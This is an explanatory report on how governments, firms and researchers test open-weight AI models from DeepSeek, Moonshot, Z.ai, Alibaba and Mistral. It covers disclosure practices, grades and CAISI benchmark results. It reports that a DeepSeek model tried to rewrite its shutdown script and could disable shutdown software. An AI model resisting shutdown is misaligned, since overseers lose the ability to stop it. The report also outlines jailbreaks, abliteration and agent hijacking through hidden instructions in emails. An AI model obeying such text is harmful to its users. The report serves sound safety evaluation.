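# Outside evaluation of AI models whose developers do little safety testing before release

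## Open weights, testing before release, and who tests afterwards

Several developers of powerful AI models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, release models for anyone to download but publish little or nothing about how they tested them for safety. Government institutes, security firms, rival laboratories, non-profit organisations and university researchers test these models, mostly after release and mostly without the developer's help, to try to find out what they can do, what they refuse and how they behave. Much of the public evidence about the models' risks comes from this outside testing, and its quality depends on what the testers had access to, how hard they tried and what they were looking for.

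### What an open-weight release is

A language model consists of a short program and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions of that text. The numbers hold everything the model has learned, including any habit of refusing dangerous requests, and anyone who has them can run the model. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 750 billion of them, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a test report by the security firm Irregular. At one byte per number, they take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

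Most people use AI through a hosted service. The weights behind ChatGPT or Claude stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send text and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safety controls, retrain it for their own tasks and run it without a commercial provider, as Axios explains in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). "Open source" is a loose name for such models, since their developers seldom release the training data or code, as Hall notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

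The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the advantages of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run the model privately, without sending data to the developer. It pays only for computing, and nobody else can alter or retire the model it is using.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can take the files down from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and post a safer version, but it cannot change or delete the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies run on private machines, their owners can share them, and nobody keeps a list of them. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

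Downloading a model also leaves some of its protections behind. The developer trains model-level safeguards, such as refusals, into the weights, so they come with the download, although UK AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often undo them easily. System-level safeguards for a hosted model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and account bans, stay on the developer's servers. A person running a downloaded copy has only the system-level safeguards they choose to build.

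### Four questions about a model

"Is it safe?" covers at least four questions, and a good answer to one says little about the rest.

A capability test sets tasks with checkable results, such as finding the flaw in a program or breaking into a simulated network. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. For the mathematics tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure, in that order. Without the prompt, the same weights scored 5 to 10% lower. On its shorter hacking tasks, UK AISI limited each model to five attempts, with at most 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. It made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open-weight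 models, so it expects its figures for them to be slightly low. A capability score is therefore best read as the minimum a model can do.

Testers check which harmful requests a model refuses, since it may be able to write an attack program but decline to. They send each request plainly, then again inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The share of attempts that work is the attack success rate. For malicious hacking requests, CAISI tries 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reports the one that works best against each model. It also grades the detail in the answers, because a model can comply and still produce nothing useful. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. Retraining can remove the refusals, and so can "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal pattern behind them. CAISI therefore describes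 its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model, because they measure misuse through prompting alone.

Another question is how the model behaves unprompted, when nobody attacks it or asks for anything harmful. Testers give it ordinary questions and tasks and look for political slant, deception, or a hidden trigger, meaning an input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. This is the hardest of the four questions to test, because testers may not know what to look for and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

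The security of a hosted model depends partly on the service around it, which includes stored conversations, user accounts, filters and, increasingly, a "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to open files and run code. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, sees much of the danger in the harness. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the permissions an agent receives. For an open-weight model, the security of the service differs at each company that hosts it.

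In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads them drops its user's task and follows them. The risk depends on both the model and the service, because the weights largely determine how readily the agent obeys, while the harm depends on what the harness lets it access. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. NIST's September 2025 announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that in the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

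Different questions need different test set-ups, and figures from different set-ups cannot be combined. When CAISI compared the capabilities of three American models with those of GLM-5.2, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide ability. For the refusal and hijacking tests, it left the safeguards on, as they are for the public. Both choices are reasonable, but GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights throughout, without a hosted service, so the refusal and hijacking tests compared a bare model with complete products. That comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to run the downloaded model, but less informative about Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

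### The order of testing

Developers that test before release tend to start with their own staff, who test the model during and after training. They then invite outsiders, such as a government institute or a specialist firm, to test it under an agreement. Before launch, they add safeguards against the problems the tests found. The developer of a closed model still controls it after launch, so it can add a filter or withdraw the model if someone later finds a weakness.

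Testing before release remains voluntary in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In December 2026, AI companies and the administration's task force agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, but the accord behind it is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

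Most open-weight models from the developers named at the start are released and downloaded before outsiders test them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July. For three weeks anyone could download the model without seeing CAISI's findings, and nobody could have recalled those copies, whatever the report found.

Some testing does happen before weights are released. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI and UK AISI published a joint study of Moonshot's Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, about a week before the weights were due to be released. A developer that launches a model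 without publishing test results may still have tested it privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### What outsiders lack, and what the weights give them

Someone who downloads a model gets almost no record of how it was made. The training data is usually missing, so a tester who finds a political slant cannot easily tell whether the developer put it there or the model picked it up from its sources. A good test score is also hard to interpret, because the training data may have included the questions. Outsiders rarely get earlier checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, which would show when a behaviour appeared and whether safety training removed it or only hid it. They also cannot see the developer's records of training runs that went wrong, what users ask for, and how attackers get around the filters. Because outsiders test after launch, the problems they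 find can no longer delay it and can only lead to a warning or a new version.

In exchange, testers get access that developers of closed models seldom grant. They can read the model's internal activity as it works, retrain it, or remove its refusals and measure what it does without them. Some of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team requires weights. Testers also don't need permission. Foerster told Hall that some providers of closed models offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attack find it much harder to get. Tests can stay secret because nothing goes back to the developer, who therefore can't recognise the tester's account and treat it differently.

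A downloaded model also stays the same, so a second team can check the first team's work on it, whereas a hosted model can change between tests. CAISI and UK AISI both tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, on largely different hacking tasks and without using Z.ai's own service. CAISI found that the closest closed model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6. UK AISI found the same on the shorter tasks, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

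Open weights stay fixed, but test results can still depend on how the model is run. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its installation worked. It also warned that the same tests might give different results through a hosted service, especially on security and safeguards. Other teams can obtain the model, but they cannot rerun several of CAISI's tests, which are private. Cost also limits who can repeat the work, since CAISI used some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which few university groups could match. Many users also run modified versions of a model, which may no longer behave like the original.

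### Who tests, and what they want

Government institutes want warning of new AI abilities before they spread. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It has a reason to report that this lag is short, though it also publishes the attempt limits and model comparisons that let readers judge for themselves. Institutes generally get access to closed models before launch through agreements that companies can decline, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

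Security firms sell protection, so alarming results can help their business. They are also potential customers for a cheap, capable model that they can run themselves. Semgrep and Graphistry each tested GLM-5.2 alongside their own tools, and in both cases a set-up that included the firm's own product scored higher. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that Semgrep's higher-scoring tool used a purpose-built workflow, so the test did not compare models alone. The tests can still be sound, but readers have to separate what the model did from what the surrounding product did.

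Rival laboratories probably have the most practice at this kind of testing and the most to gain from a bad result, because they sell competing models. A laboratory that keeps its own weights closed also has a stake in the debate over whether open release is dangerous. Non-profit evaluators have no competing model to sell, but they need funding and attention, and alarming findings make both easier to get. Academics need publishable results, which favours inventing new attacks over the routine work of running the same test on every new release. Journals are also slow for a field in which a model can lose its lead within weeks.

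These interests affect a tester's choice of question, comparison models and headline, but none of them makes a measurement false.

### CAISI's mandate

CAISI has published some of the most detailed reports on Chinese models, and its instructions are explicit. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, gives it two tasks concerning foreign models. The first, in a passage on free speech and American values, is to research frontier models from China and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship. The second, in a later passage on national security, is to assess the security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that may come with adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (deliberately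 planted hidden triggers). These assessments are also to cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

The same plan treats American models differently. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan addresses political bias in American models through federal purchasing rules and does not call for published CAISI evaluations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, read the instruction on talking points as clearly aimed at the growing popularity of Chinese models. The instruction does not cover French models such as Mistral's.

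Officials present CAISI's work in terms of US national interest. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of US AI abroad and tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas. The reports themselves are more measured. The one on GLM-5.2 rates the model as probably more resistant to agent hijacking than other open-weight models, which does not help sell American AI. CAISI's mandate is a better guide to what it tests for, and in which country's models, than to whether its results are accurate.

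An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page still lists voluntary agreements with developers and the search for backdoors in adversaries' systems among the centre's duties.

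CAISSI's independence is less settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. An Associated Press report the next month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a centre with no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and an informal request to report to a White House office. Critics quoted in the report feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The report also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. In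 early December, however, NIST's news page listed a new CAISSI draft, open for public comment, on how to evaluate the extra ability that AI gives its users.

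## What these developers test and publish before release

Developers that describe their safety testing usually do so in a model card, a technical report or a safety framework. A model card is the page that accompanies the weights and lists the model's size, licence and test scores. A technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built the model. A safety framework is a policy stating which dangers the developer checks for and which results would delay or stop a release.

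An open-weight developer can publish detailed safety results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, includes a chapter of them. Each model answered 88 sets of safety questions in English, which produced 16,458 graded answers per model. In another 311 tasks, K2-Horizon worked as an agent with a browser, files and code. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were attempts to hijack the agent, and some were harmless, to check that a safe agent was still useful. The K2 team also ran Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both parts, and GLM-5.2 through the agent tasks. The team chose its own tests and comparison models, and an AI model graded the chat answers, but readers can at least see what the team did and dispute it.

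### Z.ai

In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI compared Z.ai's published results on general capability with its own. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written. For each of cyber capability, agent security and safeguards, CAISI noted that the developer "did not self-report results". Z.ai clearly had the staff and computers to run benchmarks, and it published the kind that helps sell a coding model. It is unclear from CAISI's wording whether Z.ai also ran safety tests and didn't publish the results.

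Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. It still had not published one in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The institute's reviewers did find Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some safety research and an incident response system. The assessment predates Z.ai's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights.

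### Moonshot AI

The model card for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, lists scores on 45 benchmarks for reasoning, coding, office work and vision, but none for refusals, jailbreaks, agent hijacking or dangerous abilities. Moonshot also issued a longer technical report, but the card is what most people see when they download the weights.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* mentions refusals in its footnotes, as a possible handicap for Moonshot's competitors. One of Moonshot's own coding benchmarks includes cybersecurity tasks, so the card lists how many tasks out of 80 other companies' models declined or handed to a weaker model: 14 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.5. The card gives no count for Kimi K3. In their joint tests, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs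 that take advantage of software flaws.

Moonshot published more about its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model on 24 October 2026, it announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version without this treatment scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot released the weights about a week and a half later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms, so people could read the result before they could download the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account unusual for a launch post, most of which was a list of benchmark gains.

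Leaving material out of training suits an open-weight model better than adding refusals, because users can strip out refusals but would have to teach the model a missing skill. But the reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than Kimi K3. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and filtering the later training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet this aim and still give hackers the best downloadable model they have ever had.

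### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's fullest public safety evaluation is of R1, a reasoning model whose weights it released in January 2025 with a paper that had no safety section. In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper with a supplementary safety report, which covered public and in-house tests, several languages and jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone had a moderate level of safety, comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and that adding DeepSeek's "risk control system" raised the level considerably. That system is a filter around the hosted service, so the better result did not apply to the downloaded copies people had already been running for eight months.

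There is little sign that DeepSeek kept up this level of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on the risk assessments they have carried out for their current flagship models. Its reviewers gave DeepSeek an F, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over an AI system. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that, for each risk, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. A model weaker than the best open-weight model only needs to pass the standard safety evaluation. A model that reaches the level of the best open-weight model needs further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee of at least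 seven people. If the model also reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will release its weights only after finding an adequate margin below the company's "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable.

The policy requires separate approvals for hosted and downloadable versions of a model. Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the hosted service's filters. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Users who download the weights can also remove the model's refusals, which DeepSeek's planned test does not cover.

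A bigger weakness is that the first two thresholds depend on what competitors have released. If another company publishes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, DeepSeek can release any model that is slightly worse at it under its standard procedure. This makes some sense, because a second model of the same ability adds less risk than the first. But if every developer followed the same rule, one careless release would loosen the release standard for all of them.

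DeepSeek also judges its own results. According to Liu, the committee includes managers and product and operations staff, with outside experts invited when needed. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing its full analyses. It will, however, state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model.

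### Alibaba

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, in July 2024, compared how often that model, GPT-4 and a Mistral model gave harmful answers about illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy. Its report on Qwen3, in May 2025, had no such comparison. A year later the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, like Z.ai and DeepSeek, had no published safety framework, and its reviewers gave Alibaba an F for risk assessment. They also noted that the company disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team each do safety work. With two teams, Alibaba presumably runs more tests than it reports.

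### Mistral and the EU code

Mistral has made the most formal promises of the five. Like Zhipu, it signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 it also agreed to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For such a model, a signatory promises to write a safety framework and to assess four risks before launch: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must test the model, usually bring in independent evaluators as well, send a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they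 carry systemic risk.

Signatories' commitment to publish is much weaker than their commitment to test. They agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore test a model thoroughly, send the results to EU regulators and publish very little.

Little information about this testing is public. The institute's reviewers gave Mistral an F for both risk assessment and safety frameworks, and their first recommendation was that it publish a full framework. They also said that its leaders consistently play down the most serious risks. Missing documents only partly explain Mistral's poor grades, because its models also did badly on the safety benchmarks the reviewers considered.

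### China's compulsory assessment

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. US law does not require this kind of testing. By April 2025 the Chinese registry held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms and was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month, according to MEXC, the website of a cryptocurrency exchange. Rejected applicants often received little explanation.

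A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A similar national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

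These tests have pass marks, and many Western products have never undergone an equivalent. But the tests mostly check the content of a chatbot's answers and do not measure hacking ability or resistance to agent hijacking.

The duty to file also applies to services, not to weights. Posting a model on Hugging Face does not in itself offer a service to the Chinese public, and the rules do not cover a foreign company that downloads the model. DeepSeek must file its own chatbot in China, and that chatbot may use the same weights DeepSeek gives away. But keyword blocks and filters can help the chatbot pass, so its approval is little evidence of how the downloadable model behaves.

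China may tighten its rules. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said China may decide that the most capable models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026). In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools that use AI to find software flaws. AsiaOne reported that the draft was still open for comment.

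### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

In the newest edition of the institute's index, from July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public documents and a survey. Moonshot was not included. The table shows the overall grade, the average score behind it (out of 4.3), and four of the six categories. Anthropic scored highest, and xAI, an American company, received a failing grade.

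| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

A company that publishes nothing about its testing fails the category even if it did test, because the reviewers have nothing to credit. Companies can fill such gaps by answering the survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. The reviewers were more lenient with Chinese companies. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one, and the Future of Life Institute explains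 that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulations they operate under.

The "current harms" category depends less on what a company publishes, because it includes benchmarks that outsiders can run on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored C- in this category, ahead of Meta's D-. Their F for risk assessment therefore reflects how little they have documented more than how their models behave.

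The institute also has a stake in some of its own indicators. Companies earn credit on one for answering its survey, and on another for endorsing the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. These 2 of the 37 indicators cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they make small differences in the overall score hard to interpret. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. The grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they do not reflect GLM-5.2, Moonshot's hacking test or DeepSeek's new policy.

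### Untested or unpublished

Some testing certainly happened out of public view. Every Chinese developer with a public chatbot in China has had to assess it for the authorities. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its systems for the most serious risks. Digitimes noted that nobody outside the company knew what the evaluation covered or when it took place, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

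Chinese companies have reasons to keep safety test results to themselves. Experts told Digitimes that Beijing watches closely for threats from AI, and that firms stay discreet to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit organisation in Singapore, said that publishing risk reports helps American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. If companies in the two countries face these different incentives, the difference in how much they publish will overstate the difference in how much they test.

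A model's behaviour can also reveal safety work that its developer never described. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even inside a jailbreak. That is unlikely unless Z.ai trained it to refuse and checked the result. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

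At least the Chinese companies that run public chatbots do some safety testing. But the evidence indicates that before mid-2026 these developers published very little about whether their models could help with serious harm, and outsiders had no good reason to assume that they had checked. Not publishing a test result is weak evidence that a company didn't run the test, but the evidence is stronger when the company publishes dozens of other scores for the same model, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.

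An unpublished test is little more useful than no test to someone deciding whether to download a model. They can't see how hard the developer tried to bring out dangerous abilities, whether the service's filters were on, or what result would have stopped the release. Whether a developer never tested or just didn't publish matters more to a regulator, because a company that never tested needs skilled staff and time before launch, while one that tested in private could disclose its results immediately.

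According to MEXC, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba argued in a paper that leading AI firms should be more transparent and adopt independent verification. A company could settle much of the doubt about what it checked by listing the tests it ran, even without the scores. DeepSeek has promised model-card statements that would come close to such a list for its future releases.

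## Capability tests run on downloaded weights

Z.ai published no figures for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, so anyone who wanted them had to test the model themselves. CAISI did, and it described the procedure in enough detail to follow from the download to the final score. It published the report on 17 July 2026, nine days after finishing it and a month after the weights came out, according to its summary (CAISI, 2026).

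### From download to score

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on cloud servers it controlled, so nobody else's filters could affect the answers. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the randomness of its word choice, and the longest available reasoning.

Small installation faults can lower a model's scores without producing an error message. To check for them, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published results, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), and reproduced Z.ai's scores. The match is good evidence that the weights loaded correctly, but weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 performed at its best as an agent, because both tests consist of separate questions with short answers, while an agent has to call tools in the right format for hundreds of steps.

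CAISI then ran nine benchmarks. Five are sets of science or mathematics questions, and the other four give the model a computer to work on:

- ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an attack. For each flaw it can earn 16 "flags", from reproducing a crash up to running any code it likes on the target.
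- CTF-Archive has 285 hard hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.
- SWE-Bench Verified has 489 reported problems from open-source software projects, which the model must fix.
- PortBench asks the model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, then checks the new version with hidden tests. It is the only one of the nine that CAISI keeps private.

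On these four benchmarks, every model used a similar simple loop of reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. CAISI set a limit of 300 messages per task on ExploitBench, 500,000 "weighted tokens" on SWE-Bench Verified and a million on the other two. Each token the model writes counts as one weighted token, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, adds 0.02. The repeats add up because an agent rereads its history at each step. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new ones, with a total input of 20 million including repeats, uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 669,000 weighted tokens.

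The table shows six of the nine results, as percentages. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not run | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
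| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

GLM-5.2 scores close to the American models on exam questions but far below them on long practical tasks. All five models score within about two points of each other on PUMaC, while GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as Mythos Preview on PortBench.

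CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the results justify that caution. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within about two points of each other on every benchmark they share except CTF-Archive, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate. V4 Pro is slightly ahead on two of the others. Z.ai's own prompt also raised GLM-5.2's scores on the three mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 would have scored below V4 Pro on all three.

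### Putting the scores on one scale

A model's average test score depends on which tests it took. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Exam designers handle this with item response theory, which uses the record of which questions each student got right to estimate student ability and question difficulty together. CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, with AI models as the students.

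Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, σ(0) gives a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. These values can also be used to predict scores on tasks a model never attempted. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive this way, from a subset of the puzzles.

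CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A 200-point gain multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points stronger has odds of 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance, and a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The same 400 points make less difference when the starting chance is very high or very low, raising a 90% chance to 99% and a 1% chance to 9%.

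CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the model at 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. By the formula, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and drawing a line for each country through the models that set a new national high. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

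The 95% confidence interval on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, but it does not account for the choice of benchmarks, which matters more. The formula assumes that each model has a single level of ability across all subjects, including mathematics and hacking. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but trailed it by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, so abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the total, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only current test in that area.

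Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro's lag was eight months, but much of the difference may come from the choice of tests. The calculation for GLM-5.2 used the nine benchmarks described above and six older ones, but no test of abstract reasoning, which was one of V4 Pro's worst subjects. The two models' scores are close on the tests they share.

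### Results from R1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI's first evaluation in this series, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of which tested security and censorship. CAISI again ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models' lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST.

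In December 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called the model a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On SMT 2025, one of the mathematics tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

| Model | Results published | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA | SMT 2025 | Best US model on SWE-Bench Verified in the same results |
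|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | September 2025 | 25.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 | Opus 4, 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 54.8 | 79.3 | 86.2 | Opus 4, 66.7 |
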